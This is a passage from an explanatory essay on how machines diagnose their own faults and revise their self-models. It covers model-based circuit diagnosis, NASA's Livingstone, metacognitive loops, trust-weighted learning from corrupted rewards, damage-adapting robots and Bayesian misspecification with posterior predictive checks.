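H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and falls towards zero as one becomes nearly certain. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result, weights it by the probability of that result, and adds up the weighted values. It then recommends the measurement with the lowest total. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

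De Kleer and Williams consider a case where each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Once F and G are known, there is a 47.8% probability that M1 is the only faulty component, and the same probability that A1 is. The program scores each possible measurement on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means no information is expected. Measuring X scores 0.28 because it distinguishes between these two most likely diagnoses, while measuring Y scores 0.94 and Z 0.97.

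X turns out to be 6, which raises the probability that A1 alone is faulty to 94.2%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. A technician who used 0.9 would stop and replace A1, even though it works correctly. The faulty parts in this example are M2, whose output is 2 too low, and A2, whose output is 2 too high, so their errors cancel at G. At this stage the true diagnosis has a probability of just under 1%.

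Two more measurements correct the mistake. Y is 4, which proves that M2 and at least one other part are faulty. Z is 6, which proves that the other is A2. The 94.2% was calculated correctly. If parts fail independently and rarely, a particular single fault is about a hundred times as likely as a particular pair, and this was one of the rare pairs. Where faults share a cause, such as overheating that damages two neighbouring parts, pairs are more common and the same calculation would give too high a probability to a single fault.

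The walking robot's problem has the same structure. Its 8-degree residual shows that the leg and the tilt sensor cannot both match the self-model, so {leg, sensor} is a conflict set with two single-fault diagnoses. The robot can tell them apart by lifting the suspect leg and balancing on the other three. A short leg would then no longer affect the tilt, but a slipped sensor would still read 8 degrees too high. Roboticists have built machines that choose such test movements themselves.

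De Kleer and Williams point out that a discrepancy between an object and its description can mean either that the object is faulty or that the description is wrong. A repairer trusts the design and looks for the broken part, while a scientist trusts the observations and looks for the error in the theory. Both use the same calculation. A robot with a short leg locates the fault as a repairer would, but it then has to change the description, as a scientist would, because it can't mend the leg.

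### What the method leaves out

The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that a faulty part behaves the same way throughout the diagnosis, which excludes intermittent faults such as loose connections. It also treats measurements as exact. In the circuit, 10 clearly differs from 12, but de Kleer and Williams note that when models and readings are imprecise, it is hard to tell whether two values conflict. The threshold problem then arises again at every step of the reasoning.

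A more basic limit is that the method can only blame components on its list. Reiter proves that a diagnosis exists only if the observations are consistent with the system description when every listed component is allowed to fail. Suppose the circuit's description treats M1, M2 and A1 as infallible and lists only M3 and A2 as components. F must then be 12 whatever M3 and A2 do, so a reading of 10 has no diagnosis, which at least shows that the description is wrong. It is worse if the list omits only the component that caused the wrong reading. If M2 and A2 are faulty but the description treats M2 as infallible, the method returns {M1} and {A1}, both of which are wrong, and nothing in the two output readings shows that a component is missing from the list.

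### Livingstone on Deep Space One

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI system called Remote Agent control of the space probe Deep Space One. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that Livingstone searched for the most likely explanation of the sensor readings, using a method that followed de Kleer and Williams.

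Livingstone received a copy of every command the executive sent to the hardware. It used the command and its model of the spacecraft to predict roughly what the sensors should show. Separate software had already sorted the raw readings into categories such as high, low and normal. For example, if the executive commanded a switch to turn off and the sensor still showed a current of 0.3 amps, Livingstone could infer that the switch was still on and recommend sending the command again. It used the same model to find the most efficient way to reach the state the executive specified.

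The General Diagnostic Engine classified each part only as working or faulty, whereas Livingstone assigned each part a *mode*. A valve could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and each mode had its own rule about the flow through it. Knowing how parts tend to fail makes it easier to choose a repair, but engineers cannot list every failure in advance. Each part therefore also had an "unknown failure" mode, which was consistent with any behaviour and let Livingstone conclude that a part had failed even if nobody had anticipated the failure.

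The faults that Livingstone had to diagnose in flight were simulated, but they looked real to the software (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). In one, the power switch of the probe's camera appeared to be stuck on, so Remote Agent abandoned its plan and made a new one that left the camera running.

Two real problems also arose, neither in the hardware that Livingstone was modelling. On the second morning, engineers saw that Remote Agent had failed to turn off the probe's ion engine as planned. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. This had never happened in ground tests, despite thousands of opportunities. By late that afternoon, engineers had traced it to a missing safeguard in the executive's code. Livingstone's models described the spacecraft's components, but this fault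 was in the executive, which used Livingstone's conclusions.

The other problem came during a second, six-hour test that Friday. A message about the state of the engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of that state was then wrong, though the error turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues report that the team knew about this weakness beforehand. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had judged this to be beyond the scope of the experiment.

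The first test had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, and the second completed the rest. These included detecting, locating and recovering from failures. The flight therefore showed that the method works on a real spacecraft's computer for faults that its model covered. Two faults that the model didn't cover also occurred, and one stopped the whole plan.

### Faults in reasoning

De Kleer and Williams allow a component in a diagnosis to be a step in a logical inference as well as a physical part, so a program that recorded its steps could diagnose its own reasoning in the same way. The story-reading program Meta-AQUA kept a record of its reasoning and used it to set its learning goals. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, describes this as pioneering work.

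Finding the cause matters because different causes of the same failure call for different learning. Suppose a program of this kind reads that a firefighter lit a fire in a dry forest, and explains the event as arson. The next sentence says that she burned a strip of brush to stop a larger fire. The explanation has failed, and the record of how the program reached it could point to any of three causes:

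- The program has no information about controlled burning. Its learning goal should be to acquire some.
- The program has the information but has filed it under forestry, so a search under firefighting did not find it. The goal should be to change the filing, since storing the same fact again in the same place would not help.
- The program has a false rule that firefighters never light fires for a good reason. The goal should be to correct the rule.

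The wrong conclusion is the same in every case, so a program with access only to its output could not choose between these goals. The record narrows the choice, as measuring X does in the circuit. A search that returned nothing is evidence for the first or second cause, and a rule used in the reasoning is evidence for the third.

The Meta-Cognitive Loop, designed at the University of Maryland, generalises this into a cycle of noting an anomaly, assessing it and guiding a response. According to Amir and colleagues' summary, the response can be a targeted change to one of the system's own modules, and this change may itself cause new anomalies for the loop to note.

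Such a loop can help a program that learns from rewards adapt faster when the rewards change. Suppose a program has learned that an action earns 10 points, and the reward suddenly changes to −10. A standard learning rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After *n* tries the estimate is −10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ, so it takes seven tries to fall below zero. A program with a metacognitive loop could note after two or three tries that the residuals are far larger than usual and all in the same direction. It could then assess this as a lasting change in the rewards and discard the old estimate or temporarily learn faster. If it moved the estimate halfway towards each new reward, one more try would bring it below zero.

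Xu applies a simpler kind of monitoring to AI agents that carry out office tasks. A second program watches the agent for warning signs, such as calling the same tool with the same inputs three times or taking unusually long, and hands the task to a person if it finds any. In Xu's test, the success rate was 75.8% without the monitor and 83.6% with it. The monitor probably did not cause most of this difference, because it handed over only 3 of 517 tasks, and only one of those succeeded. The unmonitored runs also averaged about ten microseconds each, too short for a language model to do any work, which suggests the tasks were simulated. Fixed triggers like these can detect that an agent is stuck without identifying the cause.

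### When the feedback itself may be wrong

The metacognitive loop in the reward example treats the new rewards as real. If the reward sensor had broken instead, discarding the old estimate would replace good information with bad. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that face this problem. Each experience is either reliable or misleading, the learner is never told which, and a single misleading experience can look exactly like a rare but true one. The learner's current beliefs also influence its actions, and therefore the data it receives next.

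This last condition can lead a learner to settle on an error and become confident in it. Suppose a machine can pull either of two levers. Lever A yields 5 points on average and lever B yields 7, but a faulty sensor subtracts 4 points from every reading for B. The machine tries both a few times, estimates that B yields 3, and from then on pulls only A. Its estimate for A becomes very accurate, its residuals are small and its behaviour is stable. Even if someone repairs the sensor, the machine's estimate for B will stay at 3, because it no longer pulls B.

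Common methods for making learning robust do not solve this problem. Many limit the effect of unusually large errors, but a consistent bias need not produce any. Running more trials averages out random errors but does not remove a bias. Zhang and colleagues state the general proposition that, in some cases of this kind, an algorithm that relies only on immediate signals such as reward or loss can converge stably on false beliefs. They support it with an informal argument instead of a proof, although the two levers are enough to show that such cases exist.

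Their proposed remedy is the Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework, which adds a second, slower loop to an ordinary learner. In their reinforcement-learning version, the *monitor* tracks three features of the learner over its last 50 updates:

- how much its policy has changed;
- how consistently it prefers the same action in a given situation;
- how much the randomness of its choices has fluctuated.

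Every 1,000 steps, the *trust estimator* sorts experiences into two clusters according to these features, one stable and one unstable. The trust *w* in an experience is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable cluster. The *regulator* then uses *w* to scale what the learner takes from that experience. An ordinary learner changes its parameters θ by the learning rate η times the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction and size of the correction. With the regulator, the update becomes

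θ ← θ − η · *w* · ∇L

An experience with a trust of 0.2 therefore changes the learner a fifth as much as it otherwise would. The learner never discards an experience entirely because of one judgement, so it can restore its trust later. Zhang and colleagues found that updating trust too often made it follow short-term noise, while updating it too rarely made the learner slow to respond when the feedback changed. Fault alarms involve the same trade-off between false alarms and late detection.

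They tested the framework mainly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In one experiment they corrupted some of the rewards during the middle part of training. Trust fell, settled at a lower level, and recovered gradually after the corruption stopped. When they added random noise that averaged zero, trust settled at a moderate to high level, as it should, since such noise makes learning harder without misleading the learner. When they reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, trust started low and rose after they restored the true rewards. But a learner's policy is unsettled early in training even with correct rewards, so some of the low trust at the start may not have come from the reversal.

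The effect on performance was less clear. Zhang and colleagues replaced 30% of the rewards with random values and trained each version of the learner five times. The average score rose from 805 to 854, but the standard deviation between runs was over 100 for both, so the gain could be due to chance. The worst score rose more, from 383 to 634. A version that monitored only changes in the policy had a slightly lower average, 837, but its worst score was higher, at 711, so the extra signals did not clearly help.

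This test was also mild. If 30% of rewards are random, the learner receives on average 0.7 times the true reward plus a constant. That ranks all behaviours in the same order as the true reward, so the corruption adds noise without favouring the wrong behaviour. The best evidence that the framework improves learning comes from a second test, which was closer to the problem it is meant to solve. Zhang and colleagues corrupted rewards only when the robot was in certain states, which can make those states look better or worse than they are. The average score rose from 1,054 to 1,914, much more than the variation between runs.

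In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether wrong labels early in training do lasting damage to an image classifier. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, then switched to correct labels. The network recovered to about 98% accuracy. Its *predictive entropy*, which measures its uncertainty over the possible answers, had dropped quickly during the mislabelled phase and stayed low afterwards. They interpret this as "epistemic lock-in", in which performance recovers but the network's internal beliefs remain distorted.

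The result does not establish that. A network that is right 98% of the time should have low entropy, and entropy normally falls during training. Zhang and colleagues also report that entropy distinguished the mislabelled phase from the later one fairly well, with a score of 0.81 where chance is 0.5. But the mislabelled phase came first, so the measure may only be separating early training from late training. They describe no comparison with a network trained on correct labels throughout, which would have shown whether the mislabelling made any difference. They also left the regulator off, so the experiment does not test whether the framework can repair a distorted belief.

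A deeper problem with using stability as a sign of reliability is that a learner can be stable while its feedback is wrong. The machine with two levers has a policy that does not change, always prefers the same action, and makes its choices with constant randomness. A trust estimator that used only these features could give the machine's experiences high trust, even though they depend on a faulty sensor. Zhang and colleagues leave open the question of when a learner's internal signals contain enough information to judge its feedback. They make no claim about cases in which an adversary adapts to the learner, where those signals may contain no such information.

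## Choosing a better self-model

Once the walking robot has diagnosed a shortened leg, it still needs a corrected self-model to plan a gait that suits the leg. It has to find that model among many candidates while making as few risky movements as possible. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University reported a four-legged robot that did this. Much of the later work on damaged robots either extends their method or argues that a robot can do without it.

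### The robot that lost part of a leg

The robot had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its body. At the start it had no information about how its parts fitted together. Its candidate self-models were simulated bodies, each with eight limbs joined in some flat arrangement of chains and branches. The robot repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. It made a movement, at first a random one, and recorded how its body tilted.
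2. A search program built 15 candidate self-models that reproduced all the recorded tilts as closely as possible.
3. The program tried out possible movements on every candidate and picked the one on which their predictions disagreed most. The robot made that movement next.

After 16 cycles, the robot used the most accurate candidate as a simulator to search for a way to move forward.

Step 3 keeps the number of movements low. Suppose three candidates remain, one with whole legs, one with a short left hind leg and one with a short right hind leg. If the robot crouches, the candidates predict tilts of 2, 3 and 3 degrees, so the result will hardly help to choose between them. If it leans back, they predict 1, 9 and −9 degrees, so any reading will contradict at least two of them. The General Diagnostic Engine chose its measurements similarly, but it needed a probability for every candidate, whereas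 disagreement can be calculated from the predictions alone.

Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover might damage itself further or fall off a cliff if it tried hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from an injury.

To test whether choosing the movements helped, Bongard and colleagues compared the method with two versions that moved at random. One made all 16 movements before it built any models, and the other updated its models after each movement. All three used about the same amount of computation, and each ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after it.

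| | Random movements, models built at the end | Random movements, models updated each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

Updating the models after each random movement made little difference before the damage, so the advantage came from choosing the movements. Still, 17 of the 30 runs with chosen movements ended with the wrong body plan, and the robot had no direct way to identify them. Runs whose candidate models agreed with each other tended to have smaller errors, with a rank correlation of 0.43, so Bongard and colleagues kept the best model from the run with the most agreement. That model had the correct body plan. The correlation is only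 moderate, though, and agreement cannot reveal an error that all the candidates share.

Using this model, the robot planned 30 ways of moving and carried them out. It moved forward fairly consistently, unlike when it moved at random. The distances it travelled differed somewhat from the predictions, probably because friction is hard to simulate.

Then the lower part of one leg came off. The robot's tilts no longer matched its predictions, so it went back to the cycle of modelling and testing, starting from its model of the intact body. The damaged leg was now 9.7 cm long, and after 16 more movements the robot's estimate of that length was off by 2.2 cm on average. This was accurate enough for the robot to plan a different gait and keep moving forward.

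At this stage the arrangement of the limbs was fixed and only their sizes could vary, so the correct explanation was among the candidates from the start. Because the candidates did not include a jammed joint or a slipped tilt sensor, the robot would have had to represent either fault as a change in limb size.

### Self-models learned from images

Bongard's candidates were simulations built from parts that a programmer had defined. Lipson and other researchers later used neural networks that learn a robot's shape or movement from cameras. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained such a network for a robot arm. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network outputs the distance from that point to the arm's surface. After training on about 7,000 poses recorded by five depth cameras, it had learned the arm's shape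 to within about 1% of the workspace.

The system detects damage by comparing two errors. The current error is the mismatch between the predicted shape and the shape the cameras now record. The original error is the mismatch for the same pose when the arm was intact. A large gap between the two errors is evidence of damage, because a mismatch that was there from the beginning would appear in both.

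The system then runs the model backwards to find the joint angles that best explain the shape in the camera images, and compares them with the angles it commanded. Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The inferred angle stayed near 90 whatever the command was, which identified the broken motor. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the system attributed the mismatch to a change in the arm's shape. After either change, the network needed 50 new poses and about eight minutes of retraining to fit the new body.

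This identification works because Chen and colleagues assumed that the cause was either a broken motor or a changed shape, but not both. A camera knocked out of position would also increase the current error, but the procedure has no category for that.

A robot cannot take five fixed cameras outside the laboratory. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (Hu, Chen and Lipson, 2022) describes a four-legged robot with 12 motors and a single onboard camera pointed at the ground ahead. Its self-model uses five recent images and a proposed command to predict how the robot's position and orientation will change. A second network estimates from the images alone how the robot actually moved. When the researchers replaced one hind leg with another whose last segment was cut in half, the robot veered right and the two networks' outputs diverged. The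 robot then moved at random for about 30 minutes, collected 7,000 steps of data, retrained its self-model and could walk forward again. The second network's estimates were used both to detect the damage and as the correct answers for retraining, so the self-model would have learned any errors in them.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023) describes a network that learns the three-dimensional shape of a robot arm using only one ordinary camera. The network predicts the arm's silhouette from its joint angles, and training reduces the difference between the predicted silhouette and the camera's image. The researchers used 10,000 images to train and validate the network and 2,000 to test it. When they replaced a straight part of the arm with a bent one, the predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera's images. They retrained the network with 10,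 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its predictions moved closer to the arm's new shape.

### Adapting in seconds

Retraining is slow because it changes the whole network. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, do most of the work before a robot is damaged. Their robot parts are plastic lattice cylinders that lengthen when a motor twists them. A lattice has a limited number of struts, so they could list 54 places where a cut or burn might occur. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders and trained a network to predict the forces on a cylinder from its deformation and a short code for its damage. They then picked 30 codes for very different kinds of damage.

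When a cylinder is damaged, the system doesn't choose one of the 30 models. It combines their predictions:

predicted force = *a*₁*W*₁ + *a*₂*W*₂ + … + *a*₃₀*W*₃₀

Here *W*ᵢ is the force that model *i* predicts, and the system sets the weights *a*ᵢ so that the sum fits a short series of measured forces as closely as possible. This is ordinary linear regression, which a computer can do almost immediately. For a single cylinder, the whole process took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds to collect data. On average, it reduced the damaged cylinder's force-sensing error by 87%.

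Avtges and colleagues also built a wrist from six cylinders and mounted it on a robot arm, which had to follow a curved surface by touch alone. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, the arm failed before reaching the end. After the system adapted, contact returned to 85%, averaged over three trials.

None of the 30 models has to match the actual damage, because a mixture of them can fit a case that lies in between. The method even worked on cylinders that the researchers had cut and then glued, although the training data included no repairs. But a technician can't tell from the mixture weights which strut is broken. The fitting also needs reliable reference forces, from a separate force sensor or a known weight, and an error in them would make the new self-model inaccurate.

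### Recovering without a diagnosis

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) argues that robots should learn to work around damage without diagnosing it, as an injured dog learns to walk on three legs without working out which bone is broken. Sensors for self-diagnosis are expensive, engineers cannot foresee every kind of damage, and a diagnosis doesn't help if it is wrong or if the robot has no plan for the fault it finds.

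An earlier algorithm from the same research group keeps the old self-model and learns where it is unreliable. Koos, Cully and Mouret tested it on a six-legged robot with 18 motors in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013). The algorithm searches for fast gaits in the self-model, a simulation of the undamaged robot. At intervals, the real robot tries one of these gaits for three seconds, and the algorithm records the difference between the predicted and the measured distance. It uses these differences to learn to predict which other gaits will not work as simulated. The search then favours gaits that are fast in the simulation and likely to work on the real robot. If a leg is broken, these tend to be gaits that hardly use it.

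A run took 25 tests and about 20 minutes. With various legs shortened, unpowered or missing, the standard gait covered at most 26 cm in three seconds, compared with 78 cm on the intact robot. The typical gait that T-Resilience found covered 30 to 65 cm, depending on the damage.

Koos and colleagues also ran their own version of Bongard's algorithm on this robot. It took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait in any of the four conditions. One condition used the undamaged robot, so failure to diagnose damage cannot fully explain the result. Koos and colleagues attribute it partly to incorrect self-models and partly to gaits that worked in simulation but made the real robot fall or walk backwards. The comparison covers only one robot and one implementation, with five runs per condition. It does not show that correcting a self-model is useless, since a correct model of the legs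 can still have the friction wrong.

T-Resilience represents how reliable the self-model is for different gaits, so it has a form of meta-awareness even though it does not identify the damage.

T-Resilience also gave some protection against bad measurements. The robot estimated its speed from camera images, and a simpler learning method sometimes settled on gaits whose estimated speed was far too high. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the measured distance differed from the simulated one. But it avoids gaits with such differences whether the measurement or the simulation is wrong. If the sensor reported only 60% of every distance, the fastest gaits would show the largest differences, and the robot would learn to avoid gaits that worked well.

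Cully and colleagues made recovery much faster by doing the search in advance. For their six-legged robot, a computer simulated 40 million gaits over about two weeks. It sorted them by how much each leg touches the ground and kept the fastest gait of each type, which left a map of about 13,000 gaits with their expected speeds. After damage, the robot tries the most promising gait and then corrects its expectations for similar ones. With a single test, the correction is

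new estimate = speed on the map + similarity × (measured speed − speed on the map for the tested gait)

Suppose the map predicts a speed of 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. For a similar gait with an expected speed of 0.28 and a similarity of 0.8, the estimate drops to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. A very different gait with an expected speed of 0.24 and a similarity of zero keeps its estimate, so the robot tries that next. One bad result can therefore rule out a family of similar gaits. The robot stops searching when a gait it has tried exceeds 90% of the highest speed the robot still expects from any gait.

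In four damage conditions, from a shortened leg to two missing legs, the robot typically needed eight trials and about one minute to find a new gait. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the standard gait. A robot arm with eight joints, tested with 14 kinds of damage, usually recovered in under 30 seconds. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, extended the idea to robots that recover most of their ability to walk while continuing their task among obstacles, without anyone returning them to the start after each trial.

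### When each approach works better

The figures below come from different robots and tasks, so they show what each method demands but do not rank the methods.

| Method | What changes after damage | New data from the real robot | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard and colleagues | Limb sizes in the self-model | 16 movements | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | The network that represents the arm's shape | 50 poses | About 8 minutes of retraining |
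| Hu and colleagues (walking robot) | The network that predicts movement | 7,000 steps | About 30 minutes of data collection |
| Avtges and colleagues (one cylinder) | The weights of 30 damage models | 30 seconds of force readings | 37 seconds |
| Koos and colleagues | Predictions of where the self-model fails | 25 short walks | About 20 minutes |
| Cully and colleagues | The expected speeds of known gaits | About 8 short walks | About 1 minute |

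Recovery without diagnosis works best when the robot has one well-defined task, can measure its success, can tolerate a few failed attempts, and has many different ways to do the task. It also depends on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one. When Koos and colleagues removed a hind leg, the robot tipped over in about half of the 25 tests, and T-Resilience did not perform statistically significantly better than a simple local search. They concluded that the robot would benefit from updating its self-model in such a case, and suggested running Bongard's algorithm first and T-Resilience afterwards.

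A corrected self-model is more useful when the robot has to do many different tasks with the same body. A model of the arm's shape will help a robot decide whether it can reach a shelf, but a map of walking speeds won't. Avtges and colleagues point out that methods which only adjust behaviour are unsuitable for sensing, because a wrist that senses force needs a model of how force deforms it. A corrected self-model can also help a technician identify which motor to replace.

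Cully's map and T-Resilience both start from a simulation of the robot's body, so both depend on a self-model. The two camps disagree only about whether to repair that model after damage or to learn which of its predictions to ignore.

### Choosing between explanations with Bayes' rule

Bongard's method keeps the candidates that fit best, without considering how likely each one was to begin with. Bayes' rule takes both into account. The probability of an explanation *h* after seeing the data is

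P(*h* | data) = P(*h*) × P(data | *h*) / Σ P(*h*′) × P(data | *h*′)

The sum in the denominator covers every candidate explanation *h*′, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. P(*h*) is the *prior*, the probability of *h* before seeing the data. P(data | *h*) is the *likelihood*, which measures how strongly *h* predicted the data.

Suppose a robot tells its arm to extend 10 cm, and the position sensor reads 6 cm. The robot considers three explanations, which are that the arm is intact (prior 0.98), its motor is weak (0.01), or its sensor reads low (0.01). The likelihood of this reading is 0.001 if the arm is intact and 0.5 under each of the other two explanations. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.00098, 0.005 and 0.005, which add up to 0.01098. Dividing each product by that total gives a probability of about 9% for an intact arm, 46% for a weak motor and 46% for a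 low-reading sensor.

Repeating the movement in open space cannot distinguish a weak motor from a sensor that reads low, because both make the reading equally likely. The robot therefore repeats the movement facing a wall 8 cm away, and a switch on its hand registers contact. If the arm is intact or only the sensor is wrong, the arm extends 10 cm and should touch the wall, so the likelihood of contact is 0.95. If the motor is weak, the arm stops at 6 cm and the likelihood is 0.05.

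| Explanation | At the start | After the 6 cm reading | After touching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 9% | 16% |
| Weak motor | 1% | 46% | 4% |
| Sensor reads low | 1% | 46% | 80% |

Moving to the wall helps because the switch does not depend on the position sensor. The two leading candidate self-models also predict different results for this movement, so Bongard's rule would have picked it too.

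### When the right explanation is missing

Suppose the programmer never considered that the sensor might be wrong. The robot starts with 99% for an intact arm and 1% for a weak motor. After the 6 cm reading, the probability of a weak motor rises to 83%. After the arm touches the wall, the probability of an intact arm returns to 79%. The calculation is correct, but the true explanation was not on the list, so it could not gain any probability. This is misspecification, the problem joint AIXI has when none of its hypotheses describes its own actions.

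Without the sensor explanation on its list, the robot grows more confident in the wrong answer as it collects more data. Suppose it repeats both tests and gets the same results, and that errors in different rounds are independent. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of a weak motor by (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.001 × 0.95), or about 26. The probability of a weak motor is 87% after two rounds and 99.5% after three. If the robot acted on this, it would command about 17 cm for a 10 cm movement, and its motor, which works properly, would push the arm 7 cm too far. With the sensor explanation on the list, that explanation would have reached 99.7% after two rounds.

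Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe the general pattern. For a large number *n* of observations, under fairly mild conditions,

P(*h* | data) ≈ P(*h*) × exp(−*n*(*d*(*h*) − *d*\*))

Here *d*(*h*) measures how far the predictions of *h* are from the true process, and *d*\* is the smallest such distance among the candidates. The probability of every candidate except the closest therefore approaches zero, even if the closest is far from the truth. In the arm example, probability concentrates on "weak motor" because an occasional contact with the wall is less improbable under that hypothesis than repeated 6 cm readings are under "intact".

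Updating cannot reveal this problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, so even when they all predict badly, the least bad one can end up with a probability close to 100%.

One remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list. Gelman and Shalizi reply that this is more than a small technical fix, because someone has to decide how likely the data would be under an explanation that nobody has specified. The robot has no basis for choosing that likelihood, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. Suppose the robot moves 1% of the prior probability from "intact" to "none of the above". After the first round of tests, the probability of "none of the above" is below 1% if the robot sets the likelihood of the results at 0.001, and 77% if it sets it at 0.4.

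### Checking predictions and adding explanations

The statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin developed another response in the 1980s, and Gelman and Shalizi build on it. A *posterior predictive check* tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data at all, rather than looking for the best candidate. The analyst uses the model to simulate many new datasets, summarises each with a number *T*, and calculates how often the simulated *T* is at least as extreme as the *T* of the real data.

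For the arm, *T* could be the number of rounds in which the sensor reads 6 cm and the hand touches the wall. In the real data, this happened in all three rounds. The robot without the sensor explanation is 99.5% sure that its motor is weak, but if it simulated three rounds from its own beliefs, it would get this result only about once in 64,000 attempts. The robot with all three explanations would get it about 11% of the time, which is unremarkable. The check therefore shows that the first robot's model fits the data poorly despite its 99.5% confidence, without needing an alternative explanation for comparison.

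The choice of *T* matters. If the robot counted only the 6 cm readings, its model would pass, because a weak motor predicts such readings half the time. Gelman and Shalizi treat a pass as good evidence only if a model that was wrong in the relevant way would probably have failed the check. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough, partly because some statisticians prefer other versions of the method.

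A failed check shows that a model is missing something but doesn't supply the missing part. Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their research on American voters. Their first model let the overall level of Republican support vary between states but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the predictions against the survey data showed that this assumption was wrong, so they let the effect of income vary too. The new model showed that the gap between how rich and poor people voted was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. They used the graphs to see where the first model failed and their knowledge of the subject to decide what to add.

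For the arm, the added explanation would be an unknown offset between the true position and the reading, which is a simple bridge hypothesis. But each new explanation lowers the prior probability of the others and may need a new kind of test. With the longer list and no wall, the robot could not have decided between the motor and the sensor, however many readings it took.

### World models that revise themselves

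Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, treat this kind of revision as a separate level of ability. A "Predictor" forecasts one step ahead, and a "Simulator" chains such forecasts together to compare plans. An "Evolver" changes its own model when predictions keep failing. Such failures may mean that some parameters are wrong, which ordinary learning can correct, or that the whole class of models is too narrow. The survey sets three conditions for an Evolver:

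- It traces the failure to a cause, using evidence that it can replay.
- It makes a lasting change, and does not merely work around the problem once.
- It tests the new model before relying on it, and can go back to the old one.

In the arm example, the wall test provides the evidence for the first condition, and storing the offset in the self-model makes the correction last. The robot would then have to show that the new model predicts movements it did not use to estimate the offset.

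By this standard, the damaged robots mostly adjusted parameters. Bongard's robot searched for the right limb sizes, and the camera-based systems retrained networks whose structure stayed the same. Some of these model classes were broad enough to include damage that nobody had specifically anticipated. But the designers decided in advance which parts of the system could be wrong, and none of the robots found its class too narrow and added a new kind of fault, such as a displaced camera.

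Chu and colleagues argue that revising a model's basic laws will require explicit symbols, like the equations of physics, because a neural network's assumptions are implicit in its structure and training. They support this mainly with examples from the history of science, so it remains a conjecture about machines.

Some recent agents built on language models write down their assumptions. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes agents that keep a list of predictive claims about their environment, each with the conditions under which it applies. The agent revises a claim when it encounters a counterexample, and it plans using only validated claims. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to programming tasks. When a program fails, a language model proposes possible causes and specifies what evidence to collect for each. The system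 then runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment and compares the result with the one expected if the proposed cause is correct.

This resembles Bongard's cycle of candidates and tests, except that nobody has to list the candidates beforehand. A language model could suggest "the sensor reads low" even if no programmer had thought of it. Both systems look for errors in a program or an environment, not in the language model itself, and neither tests a cause that the model doesn't propose.

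## When the faulty system is also the judge

A damaged robot has to decide which candidate self-model fits its readings best, and an agent that revises its written assumptions has to decide whether a test has contradicted them. Whatever makes that decision can be faulty too. This leads to an objection to self-diagnosis, which has three steps:

1. A system evaluates candidate self-models with its own faculties, such as its sensors, memory and rules of inference.
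2. A defect in those faculties can bias the evaluation.
3. The system may therefore prefer a self-model that hides the defect.

### Which faults reach the judge

Step 1 holds even for a system that gets outside help. A robot that consults a technician's spirit level still has to read it with its own camera and use its own software to decide whether to accept the reading. But no single judgement uses all of a system's faculties. The robot doesn't use its short leg to compare predicted tilts with measured ones, so it can judge the leg with undamaged parts.

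Step 2 is true only of some defects. Suppose a robot gives each candidate self-model an error score and picks the one with the lowest score. A fault that adds 5 to every score doesn't change which one it picks. Random errors average out over repeated tests, so a lasting bias requires a fault that favours the same candidates each time.

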